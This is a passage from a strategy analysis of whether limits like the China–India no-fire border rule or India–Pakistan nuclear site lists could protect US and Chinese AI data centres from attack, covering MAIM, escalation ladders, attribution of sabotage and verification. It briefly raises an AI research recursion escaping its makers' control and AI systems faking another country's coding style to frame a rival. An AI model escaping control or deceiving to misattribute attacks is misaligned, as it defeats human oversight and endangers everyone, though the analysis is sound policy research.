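The restrictions on Soviet pilots are the strongest support for Carson's argument. Keeping the pilots away from the front made them less useful in the war, and it could not hide them from American intelligence, which already knew about them. But it did prevent the capture of a pilot, which Washington would have found hard to explain away. Paul Nitze, a senior State Department official at the time, recalled that officials feared the public would demand action if it learned the Soviet pilots were involved.

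The silence may have had other reasons. Announcing what American listeners had heard would have told Moscow that the Americans were monitoring its radio traffic. In *In the Shadow of International Law* (2020), Michael Poznansky offers a competing explanation for covert intervention in general: governments hide operations that break international law to avoid looking like hypocrites. He studied American attempts to overthrow governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, where the risk of a world war was usually lower. His explanation might account for some of Moscow's secrecy in Korea, but not for Washington's, since the Americans would have been exposing someone else's conduct.

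Carson's argument also explains the silence better than it explains why Truman spared the bases. Truman's allies opposed widening the war, and he wanted to save his bombers for a possible war in Europe. He might have left Manchuria alone even if the Soviet pilots had flown openly, though that restraint would have been harder to defend politically.

In his Stimson Center paper, Clary counts only three cases of serious, deadly fighting directly between nuclear states: the Sino-Soviet clashes of 1969, the Kargil war of 1999 and the fighting of May 2025. He leaves out the Korean War, perhaps because he doesn't count covert fighting as direct.

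### Listing a site or hiding it

A government that lists a site tells its rival exactly what it wants spared, but also where to aim. For a rough calculation of when listing is worthwhile, suppose that in a war the rival will respect the list with probability q, and that a listed site is lost if it doesn't. An unlisted site has a probability v of being hit anyway, because the rival finds it or hits it by mistake. Listing is then safer if 1 − q, the probability of losing a listed site, is less than v.

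A large reactor is easy to find, so v might be 0.4, and listing it makes sense if q is above 0.6. For a well-hidden warhead store, v might be 0.05, and q would have to be above 0.95. These numbers are invented, but they may help explain why a government would list its reactors and leave out its most secret sites. The doubts about the Indian and Pakistani lists concern such omissions. Giving vague coordinates is a compromise, as would be a no-strike list that named only some data centres.

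Mehmood rejects the objection that the lists help an attacker, arguing that the coordinates are imprecise and that neither country could destroy all the other's weapons at once. This is persuasive for well-known sites but less so for a secret one, where even a rough location narrows the search.

A tacit limit needs no such disclosure. Washington needed no list of Manchurian airfields, and the Yalu was an obvious boundary of the kind Schelling describes. But an unwritten limit is easier to misread. In October 1950 China's premier, Zhou Enlai, warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided Korea before the war. Washington took the warning for a bluff, the troops crossed, and China entered the war.

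A written limit prevents that sort of mistake only for the targets it covers, as the alarm over Nur Khan showed. It also does little about accidents, for which quick explanations matter more. On 8 October 1950, two American fighters strafed a Soviet airfield near Vladivostok by mistake. Within two weeks, the United States admitted the error at the United Nations and offered to pay for the damage. India and Pakistan had a treaty and a military hotline, yet 15 months passed before an Indian general publicly suggested that a stray drone had hit the Kirana Hills.

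## What limits have been proposed on attacks against AI facilities?

No treaty specifically bars attacks on AI facilities, whereas India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations. The best-known proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would not ban attacks on AI facilities either. Under MAIM, states would threaten to sabotage any rival project that sought AI dominance, starting with mild measures and using physical strikes only if those failed. Critics object that nobody could tell when a project had gone too far, and that sabotage would only delay it. Data centres have already been attacked in an ordinary war, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres in two Gulf states in March 2026.

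### Why would a state attack a data centre?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

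1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else, and might even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use this power peacefully.
3. The likeliest route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement and each generation designs the next.
4. A recursion could also escape its makers' control, which would endanger their allies as well as their enemies.
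5. Rivals therefore have a strong motive to disrupt the project before it succeeds.

They also have the means, according to Hendrycks and Khoja. The leading projects need hardware worth billions of dollars, in buildings that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Security at most laboratories is lax. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

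The third step is the most disputed. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two AI policy researchers, doubt that one country could get decisively ahead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Both claims are forecasts, because no laboratory is known to have handed its research over to AI entirely.

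The idea of bombing data centres is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in TIME magazine for an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* quotes his view that the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The airstrikes he proposed would enforce a ban agreed between governments, whereas a state could make MAIM's threats without a treaty.

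### The ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, which runs from quiet measures to open war:

1. Intelligence agencies spy on the project to learn how far it has got and where it is vulnerable.
2. Insiders or hackers sabotage it covertly, for example by quietly spoiling a training run.
3. Hackers attack it openly, for example by disabling the cooling system or a nearby power plant.
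4. Armed forces strike the data centres, though the paper suggests that this will probably be unnecessary.
5. The attacking state widens the conflict and threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting with milder measures gives the other government a chance to back down before the damage becomes serious. It also suits an attacker who can find out whether those measures will work only by trying them.

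The three men want states to explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance. They also want large data centres built far from cities, so that fewer civilians die in an attack, and rivals to be more open with each other about their work, for instance through inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja add that governments should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection itself as a drastic escalation.

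Only some of these ideas would restrict an attacker:

| Proposal | What it would do | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Climb the ladder one rung at a time | Postpone physical strikes until milder attacks have failed | Weapon limit, but a temporary one |
| Attack only destabilising projects, such as a recursion | Spare ordinary AI services and research | Target limit |
| Build data centres far from cities | Let an attacker hit a data centre without hitting a city | Makes a target limit easier to keep |
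| Allow inspections | Help rivals tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones | None, but it supports the target limit |
| Avoid heavy protection | Keep projects vulnerable to sabotage | None; it restricts the defender |

The limit on weapons is much weaker than the no-fire rule on the China–India border. Soldiers there are not supposed to open fire in a face-off, while a government that follows the ladder may bomb a data centre once it has tried everything else. The limit on targets no longer applies on the top rung, where the attacker threatens assets unconnected with AI.

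The limit on targets is also unclear at lower levels. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* interprets the proposal as including strikes on the energy infrastructure that AI training needs. A power plant beside a data centre may also supply homes and hospitals, so an attacker could technically comply with the limit and still cut off a town's electricity.

Putting data centres in remote areas would save lives in a strike but make the strike easier to order. The no-firearms rule may similarly have made confrontations in the Himalayas easier to start.

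### Can a rival see the red line?

A red line is the point at which a state says it will act. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. He says such a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

The MIRI essay, which gives its author's opinion, not necessarily the institute's, calls the lack of clear and visible red lines MAIM's biggest problem. The point when research becomes fully automated is about the last moment anyone could react, so an attacker who waits for it has almost no room for error. Laboratories are also approaching that point gradually. Each new model does a little more of the research, and no single step obviously justifies an attack.

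Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, does not help much. A laboratory that trains a model to write better software will also make it better at AI research, even if that was not the goal. Developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and they can extend its abilities after training by giving it new tools. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities from stolen documents and intercepted messages.

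Inspections would help, but the MIRI essay argues that MAIM's way of obtaining them is circular. States are supposed to gain access by threatening to sabotage projects that cross the line, but without access they cannot tell which projects have crossed it. They would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, and governments tend to resist that sort of blackmail.

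Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid.

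That comparison is of limited help because a recursion would be harder to detect than a national blackout. Everyone would notice a blackout, so a would-be attacker is unsure only about how the United States would respond. With a recursion, governments would also be unsure whether it had happened.

The MIRI essay suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to observe than a research programme's progress. But such a line would prevent advanced AI altogether, including its benefits, whereas MAIM is meant to let most AI development continue. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might need earlier red lines with wider safety margins, and say that inspections could make such lines credible.

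### Would sabotage stop a project?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that deterring AI projects is unlike deterring nuclear attacks. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Wildeford and Delaney's doubts include whether retaliation would be reliable and whether a victim could identify its attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither reliable retaliation nor attribution. The sabotage comes before the rival has won, so it isn't retaliation, and the prospect of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible.

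This answer fits badly with the ladder. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that when other communication fails, the early attacks serve as a warning to a rival that it has crossed a line. A government that doesn't know who spoiled its training run, or whether the run failed on its own, will not recognize the warning.

The MIRI essay focuses more on the risk that sabotage would only cause delay. Developers watch a training run closely and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips may differ in make, location and operator, and someone can switch off the power before malware reaches them all. Missiles and drones also have difficulty reaching enough of the hardware.

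Suppose a project needs another 12 months of work, and an attack every three months undoes one month of it. The project then makes two months of net progress every three months and finishes after 17 months. To stop it for good, each attack would have to undo all progress made since the previous one.

The MIRI essay describes two tabletop exercises in which the players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides kept going at a slower pace. Its author had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, but admits that the sample is small. The players also don't face the real consequences of a war.

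Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well carry on.

Suppose halting is worth 0 to the government, success is worth G, and a successful attack leaves it worse off than halting by c. If the attack succeeds with probability p, carrying on has an expected value of (1 − p)G − pc. The threat deters the government only if this value is negative, which requires p to be greater than G/(G + c).

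- If c is 0, as the RAND argument roughly assumes, only an attack that is certain to succeed can deter.
- If G is 10 and c is 5, p must be above 67 per cent.
- If G is 100, because the prize is world dominance, and c is still 5, p must be above 95 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they show where the RAND objection is strong. For a spoiled training run, c is small, since the government loses little more than it would by halting. For a physical strike, c is larger, because a government that halts can keep its data centres for other uses. The attacks that are safest to carry out therefore deter least, and a firm rule allowing only mild weapons would weaken the threat MAIM depends on. The MIRI essay similarly predicts that a state would have to threaten punishment beyond the AI project itself, which is much more likely to escalate.

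Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a government would continue its project against a determined rival, but they argue that MAIM would be worthwhile even if one did. The government would have to spend money protecting the project, might choose less dangerous research methods, and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. This is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying the threat would prevent the project.

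### Coercion or self-defence?

Rehman and colleagues also call the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this criticism mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and its rivals are only trying to preserve some balance of power.

The threat is coercive whether or not it is justified, because it is meant to make another government give up something it wants. Whether it is justified depends on whether that government is seeking dominance, and the state making the threat would decide that for itself. After the Galwan clash, both governments said their soldiers had been defending themselves.

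Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet regard building superintelligence as a grave escalation. They expect norms to adapt to strategic realities, and point out that keeping the peace through the threat of mutual nuclear destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but governments accepted nuclear deterrence after seeing what the bomb had done to two cities, whereas they would have to accept the new norm based on forecasts of what superintelligence would do.

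Their closest precedent for MAIM is the pre-emptive American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This precedent is not reassuring, because five months after they published the comparison, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, a country without nuclear weapons.

### What Jacob Stokes proposed

In September 2026 several news sites reported that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wanted the United States to consider bombing Chinese data centres. Stokes is now at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The stories were based on CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which he published on 27 August. It is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can match human performance on a wide variety of tasks.

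Stokes attached conditions that the headlines mostly left out:

- He was writing about a hypothetical world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and made no forecast that it would arrive.
- The case for drastic action arises if China is about to reach AGI first or has done so.
- The targets would be the data centres that train and run the Chinese AGI system, and a strike could come before the system was finished.
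- Officials would first have to work out which facilities to hit and with which weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war.

He formally recommends that the government hold an exercise to rehearse when and how the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, but he does not recommend carrying out a strike.

Stokes also distinguishes between means of attack. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The French technology site Developpez.com reports in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* that he calls bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. His ranking resembles the MAIM ladder, but he does not propose that the two countries agree on it.

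Parts of Stokes's own report weaken the case for a strike. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, and might fail. He also warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment, so a president could order an attack without knowing whether it was too early, too late or unnecessary. Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend the threat of sabotage, think the term "AGI" means too little to serve as a threshold that guides a rival's behaviour.

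The reaction in the Chinese-language press was hostile. 华侨网's *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), whose headline calls the idea of military strikes on Chinese data centers extremely reckless, acknowledges that a think tank does not decide American policy but says that discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. It also quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned that an attack could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers.

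### Data centres hit in the Gulf

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks are a precedent for physical strikes on data centres, but they are a poor test of MAIM because Amazon rents out computing power for many purposes, and there is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The attacks also weren't between two nuclear-armed states.

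The data centres belonged to an American company but stood in other countries, which raises a problem for any target limit. If Washington and Beijing promised not to attack each other's AI facilities, they would have to decide whether that included American data centres in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes the choice of where to build as increasingly strategic rather than merely commercial, and raises the question of which facilities and uses are suitable for which countries. The two governments would face a similar question in drawing up a list of protected sites.

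### Talks between Washington and Beijing

CNAS notes that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The public tone remained competitive, and in July President Trump said that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". In *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, Greminger (2026) quotes with concern both this remark and Trump's statement that America's goal must be "to dominate the future". A Chinese official who accepted Hendrycks and Khoja's argument could cite those words as evidence of an American bid for dominance.

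After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these were (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). The announcements, as reported, include no promise to spare data centres or to rule out any means of attacking them.

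The incident channel could still make an unintended clash less likely. If cooling failed at a large Chinese data centre, Beijing could ask Washington whether it was responsible before deciding how to respond. A denial would be weak evidence, because a government that had chosen covert sabotage would be unlikely to admit it. The channel would be more useful when neither government had intended the damage, for example if malware spread beyond its target or an AI system caused harm that its developers had not foreseen.

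## Would a limit like the border rule hold for AI facilities?

A ban on physical strikes against AI facilities could probably hold between the United States and China as long as neither expects the other to win the AI race outright. A missile strike is as easy to recognise as a rifle shot, and either country could retaliate for one later. But a government that thinks its rival is about to gain a permanent advantage has little reason to preserve a ban meant for a continuing rivalry. The ban would also leave both countries free to sabotage each other's data centres with malware, and the victim might need months to find out who was responsible.

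The United States and China have not tried such a limit on AI facilities, so any rating of how well one would work is inferred from the border record, the theory and a few recent incidents. The numbers in the calculations are invented.

### Four candidate limits

The two governments could agree on, or drift into, at least four different limits:

1. **No physical strikes.** Neither state damages the other's AI facilities by force, but both put up with cyberattacks.
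2. **No attacks at home.** Neither state attacks AI facilities on the other's home territory by any means.
3. **No deaths.** Either state may attack AI facilities as long as nobody dies.
4. **No attacks on listed sites.** The two states exchange lists, as India and Pakistan do, and spare the sites on them from every kind of attack.

The table rates each limit on the five properties that help a limit last.

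| Limit | Sharp line | Visible breach | Agreed geography | Low cost of compliance | Ability to answer a breach later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical strikes | High | High | Medium | High for now | High for now |
| No attacks at home | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | High for now |
| No deaths | Low | Medium | High | High | High for now |
| No attacks on listed sites | High | Medium | High | Medium | High for now |

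The ban on physical strikes is the closest to the no-fire rule. An air force knows whether it has launched a missile, and the victim soon knows too. Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in early March 2026. Within two days, late on 2 March, the company announced that two in the United Arab Emirates had been "directly struck" and that a drone had landed near a third in Bahrain, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

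Covert sabotage makes the line between physical attacks and cyberattacks less clear. Delaney suggests that a state could hire criminals in the rival's country to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's grid connection. The damage would be physical, but the victim would have the same doubts as after a cyberattack. Geography is rated only medium because there are American-owned data centres in the Gulf and other third countries. Both states give up little under the ban today, since they can still spy and hack.

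If the United States and China banned attacks on each other's home territory, the ban would cover cyberattacks, which Delaney describes as already normalised, so both states would probably break it from the first day. Complying would also deprive each of its main means of slowing the other down. The ban would clearly apply to Texas and Inner Mongolia, but it is unclear whether it would apply to Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). China claims the island, so if its missiles hit a chip factory there, Beijing could say it had not attacked another state's territory. Disputed territory causes the same problem along the Line of Actual Control in the Himalayas.

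This limit would not protect data centres in third countries. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the Iranian attacks disrupted banking and payments. Strikes on such data centres would therefore also harm people who have nothing to do with the AI race.

A ban on killing doesn't depend on a map, and an attacker can comply with it without giving up much. But a commander has to order a strike before knowing whether a technician will be in the building, and a patient may die later because the strike cut off a hospital's power. At Galwan, some of the men probably died of falls and cold, so no officer could have known beforehand whether a brawl would break such a rule. The ban could even encourage attacks on remote, largely automated sites. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says that states may have a lower threshold for fighting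 that kills few people or none.

Lists would define exactly where the limit applied, including in the Gulf. But just as governments list reactors and leave out warhead stores, a government would list its ordinary data centres and leave out its most secret project, which is the one its rival fears. If it did list that project, the rival would have to promise not to attack what it most wanted to stop. A list would also go out of date faster for data centres than for reactors, because an operator can switch chips from serving customers to training a new model with no change visible from outside.

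All four limits score the same on retaliation, because the wording of a promise does not change what either country can do if the other breaks it. The ban on physical strikes scores best overall. A short list could support it by specifying which overseas sites it covers.

### The cooling fails

Suppose a cluster of tens of thousands of chips is training a new American model during a week of tension with China. The cooling pumps stop, and the chips overheat and shut down automatically.

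Within a day the operator will know which pumps stopped and when, and may have found a wrong command in the control system, but it probably won't know whether a tired technician, faulty software or an intruder sent the command. The table compares the operator's position with that of a soldier near the LAC who hears a shot, and with that of a company whose building has been hit by a missile.

| What the victim can know within a day | Rifle shot | Missile strike | Cooling failure |
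|---|---|---|---|
| Did anybody attack? | Someone fired | Yes | Often unknown |
| Which country was responsible? | Usually clear to the soldiers there | Usually clear | Probably unknown |
| Did its government order it? | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |

The soldier is unsure what the other side meant. The operator cannot even be sure that there is another side.

An accidental failure at a data centre can look like sabotage. In November 2025 a data centre near Chicago that handles trillions of dollars of trading a day went down for ten hours. According to a confidential report described by Carrier Management (2025), staff had switched the cooling towers to a cold-weather mode the day before without following the proper procedure, and their first attempts at repair made the problem worse. The owner, CyrusOne, publicly blamed human error more than a week later (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center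 Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025), though its engineers surely knew sooner. If the same thing had happened to an AI cluster during a crisis, officials might have mistaken the botched repair for a second act of sabotage.

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem with nuclear tests, because seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Policing a complete ban therefore required on-site inspections. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. A ban on physical strikes that tolerates cyberattack would be the same compromise, since it would prohibit only what each side can detect.

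### How long does attribution take?

Publicly attributing a cyberattack usually takes weeks or months. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which draws on a European database of cyber incidents, shows that most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, but some take 50 months or longer. Official and legal attributions tend to be slower than leaks or attackers' claims of responsibility. States very rarely investigate together and issue a joint finding.

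These figures probably overstate the delay for a cluster that is knocked offline. They are measured from the start of an incident, and a spy can sit in a network for months before anyone notices, whereas an operator notices a dead cluster at once. A government may also know who was responsible long before it says so. Lee (2021), in *Strategic Publicity*, studied public accusations by the American government from 2010 to 2020 and found that relations with the accused state had no systematic effect on their timing. The timing depended on which organisation made the accusation, since prosecutors, for instance, work differently from intelligence officials. A rival therefore can't infer much from how quickly Washington makes an accusation.

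Punishment takes even longer. In the European Union, months or years pass between a cyber incident and sanctions, according to SWP, a German foreign-policy institute. AI may also make attackers harder to identify. Wildeford and Delaney expect that an advanced system could imitate another country's coding style and methods. A third country could then frame one rival for an attack on the other.

False alarms matter a great deal for any limit that covers cyberattacks. Suppose the two countries have 40 large training clusters between them, and each cluster has a 2 per cent chance per round of an unexplained failure. If each government blames its rival for every failure, the chance of at least one false accusation in a round is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55 per cent. In the earlier model, multiplying the weight on the next round, d = 0.8, by the 0.45 chance of no false accusation gives 0.36. This is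 below the threshold of 0.5, so restraint isn't worthwhile. If the governments wrongly blame each other for only one failure in ten, the chance of a false accusation drops to about 8 per cent, the product rises to 0.74, and restraint is worthwhile again.

The ban on physical strikes mostly avoids this problem. A cooling failure would not violate the ban even if a rival's hackers caused it, so a mistaken accusation need not end the ban. This is the best argument for tolerating cyberattacks, though a furious government might still retaliate with missiles.

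### What could inspectors see?

Researchers have done much more work on verifying promises about how states develop AI than on verifying promises not to attack it. The second kind is easier to check where the attack is physical, because a strike leaves evidence such as a crater in a data centre's roof. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty also relied on physical evidence, measuring neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Fujimoto and Benz argue that nobody has an equally objective test for the harm an AI system might do.

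The fullest survey of the harder problem is by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, who reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely independent ways to check what a state is doing with thousands of AI chips:

- security features built into the chips, which could log what they are used for
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
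- sensors that record physical quantities such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary espionage

The last three could begin with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people would keep a secret or lie. A determined state could probably get around the first three until engineers solve many problems.

Some of these methods might help investigate sabotage, although none is meant to catch a saboteur. For example, a tamper-proof record of power use could show whether a cluster failed because it lost electricity or because its chips overheated first. That would narrow the possible causes without identifying a culprit. The same record could also help an attacker choose the best moment to strike. Daley warns more generally that each added assurance may expose something of strategic value.

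Checking whether a list is complete would be especially difficult. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. Because finding them seems so difficult, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead. Without that tracking, two governments would have to take each other's lists largely on trust, as India and Pakistan do.

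| Possible breach | Could the victim or inspectors see it? |
|---|---|
| A missile or drone strike | Yes, within a day or two |
| Sabotage by hired criminals | The damage yes, the sponsor often not |
| Malware in a cooling system | Perhaps, after weeks or months |
| A secret data centre left off a list | Doubtful without tracking chips |
| A secret training run at a known site | Not reliably with today's tools |

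The last row is not strictly an attack, but it matters because fear of a secret project gives a state a reason to attack it. Each state would have less reason to strike if it could see that its rival was not about to pull far ahead. Daley therefore considers a modest bargain in which each side warns the other of very large training runs, with no cap on their size. He concedes that a state expecting a lasting monopoly would have no incentive to join.

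### If the rival is about to win

Soldiers keep the no-fire rule partly because their patrols will meet again next season. Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint* that promises between states work the same way, since other countries can hold a state to its word only if they will have later opportunities to punish it. AI might give one state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way against any rival indefinitely. Such a state might stop caring what the others could do.

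In the repeated game, this belief raises h, the chance that the rivalry ends before the next round. With payoffs of 5 for breaking the limit first, 3 for mutual restraint and 1 after a collapse, and d = 0.8, restraint was the better choice only while h was at most 37.5 per cent. That calculation assumed that breaking the limit did not change h, but a strike on the rival's AI project is meant to lower h by keeping the rivalry going.

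Suppose that a defeated state gets 0 in every later round and that a strike removes the danger of defeat completely. Then:

1. A state that keeps the limit expects 3/(1 − 0.8(1 − h)), which simplifies to 3/(0.2 + 0.8h).
2. A state that strikes gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + 0.8/0.2, or 9.
3. Restraint pays if 3/(0.2 + 0.8h) is at least 9, so h can be at most about 17 per cent.

The risk of losing the AI race that a government will tolerate before it bombs AI facilities has fallen by more than half, so a government that would have accepted a one-in-four chance of losing now prefers to bomb them.

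The main objection is that a strike may only cause a delay. Nearly two months after the Iranian attacks, Amazon said that restoring its Gulf operations would take several more months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Wildeford and Delaney add that developers could move training to other sites. If a strike halves h instead of removing it, the highest risk at which restraint is the better choice rises from 17 to about 27 per cent. But a government that is only six months behind might still think a six-month delay worthwhile.

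Retaliation changes the result more. If a strike removes the danger but starts a conflict that leaves both states with 0 per round, striking is worth only the initial 5, and restraint is the better choice until h reaches 50 per cent. If the conflict might turn nuclear, the later payoffs could be far below zero, and restraint could be better at almost any h.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calculates when a first strike is worthwhile in a nuclear standoff. The prize must be worth more than (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the destruction if that fails and I is the initial outlay. With I = 10 and D = 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020 if π is 50 per cent and 9,100 if it is 10 per cent. The paper concludes that the risk of retaliation does not restrain a race to human-level AI, because the loser could not strike back at the winner.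 That may be true of racing, but the risk of retaliation would still apply to bombing a data centre, because a nuclear-armed country would still have its missiles afterwards.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, and they add that officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that Washington risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might take such a risk again if it could see the rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Researchers differ widely on how likely that is. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end, and work by Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end.

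Uncertainty probably helps on balance. A government would have to believe that a decisive advantage is possible, that its rival is about to get one and that the rival would use it to destroy or subjugate other states. Patell and Guest argue that doubt about any of these, or hope of catching up later, makes reassurance easier. As a rough illustration, if a government gives each belief a probability of 50 per cent given the ones before it, the danger is about 12 per cent, below even the 17 per cent threshold. At 60 per cent each, the danger is about 22 per cent, above that threshold. The MIRI essay on MAIM argues, however, that deeply uncertain leaders may also assume the worst and act early.

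So the limit would be most secure while AI progress looked gradual and the two countries stayed close in capability. If one of them suddenly pulled ahead, the limit would depend mostly on the fear of nuclear war.

### Would the conflict move to cyberattack?

If two AI rivals agreed not to use missiles against each other's facilities, their rivalry would very probably shift to other methods, much as the border rivalry shifted to clubs and road building. Cyberattack would be the main permitted way to hold a rival back, and both sides would have strong reason to invest in malware, hired saboteurs and theft.

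Some of this would be an improvement. A co-author of the MAIM paper, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counts stealing a model as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft leaves the original model running and hurts nobody directly. It may also calm the country that was behind, though more parties would then have a dangerous system.

Worse, attackers might target people instead of buildings. Delaney's list of ways to slow a rival includes assassinating its leading AI researchers. A rule that protected only facilities would not cover that, just as the ban on opening fire did not cover iron rods. The two governments could add a ban on killing, which is too weak as the main limit but would be useful here.

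Tolerating cyberattacks as a safety valve also works only while the attacks are effective. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible, after which a state might consider missiles. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM could for this reason advise against the strongest cybersecurity. Few companies would agree to leave a multibillion-dollar cluster easy to hack to make bombing less likely, and criminals could exploit the same weakness.

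Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems, and so misjudge its own strength. Each army on the border can see roughly how well the other is equipped with clubs for a brawl, but neither government can tell how much malware the other has.

### What could the two governments copy?

The rule would need only one sentence: neither country will use missiles, drones, bombs or saboteurs to damage the other's AI facilities. The drafters should say whether it still applies in a war, which the 1996 Agreement left unclear for its own limits. Delaney thinks strikes on AI infrastructure would seem much less outlandish once fighting had broken out over Taiwan. A rule that lapsed in wartime might therefore not apply when strikes were most likely, but one that covered wartime would be harder to agree on.

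**An agreed drill.** The 2005 Protocol tells two patrols what to do before they have settled who is trespassing. A drill for AI incidents could work in the same way, before anyone has settled the cause:

1. The operator preserves its logs and the damaged equipment.
2. The victim's government asks the rival about the incident within hours, through the new channel for AI incidents.
3. Neither side uses physical force in response while engineers look for an ordinary explanation.
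4. The victim tells the rival when it has found one.

The fourth step takes almost no effort and would end many false alarms. The third is the hardest. A waiting period of a few days would be long enough to catch some human errors, but judging by the attribution record, it would often expire before investigators had identified a saboteur. The drill would therefore be better at preventing retaliation for accidents than at handling real attacks.

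Each government would also have to know its own policy. The United States lacks a clear strategy for responding to attacks on AI infrastructure, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), which recommends a detailed classified plan and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. A vague statement might deter some attacks, but it would still have to spell out the rule on physical strikes, because a rival has to know the rule to follow it.

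Border commanders know each other through flag meetings and hotlines. This would be harder to copy for AI facilities, because companies run most of them. If a facility's pumps stopped, the person who knew why would be an engineer, and lawyers might tell him to say nothing. Each country would need a small technical office with the authority to get answers from companies at any hour, and its staff should meet their counterparts before the first emergency.

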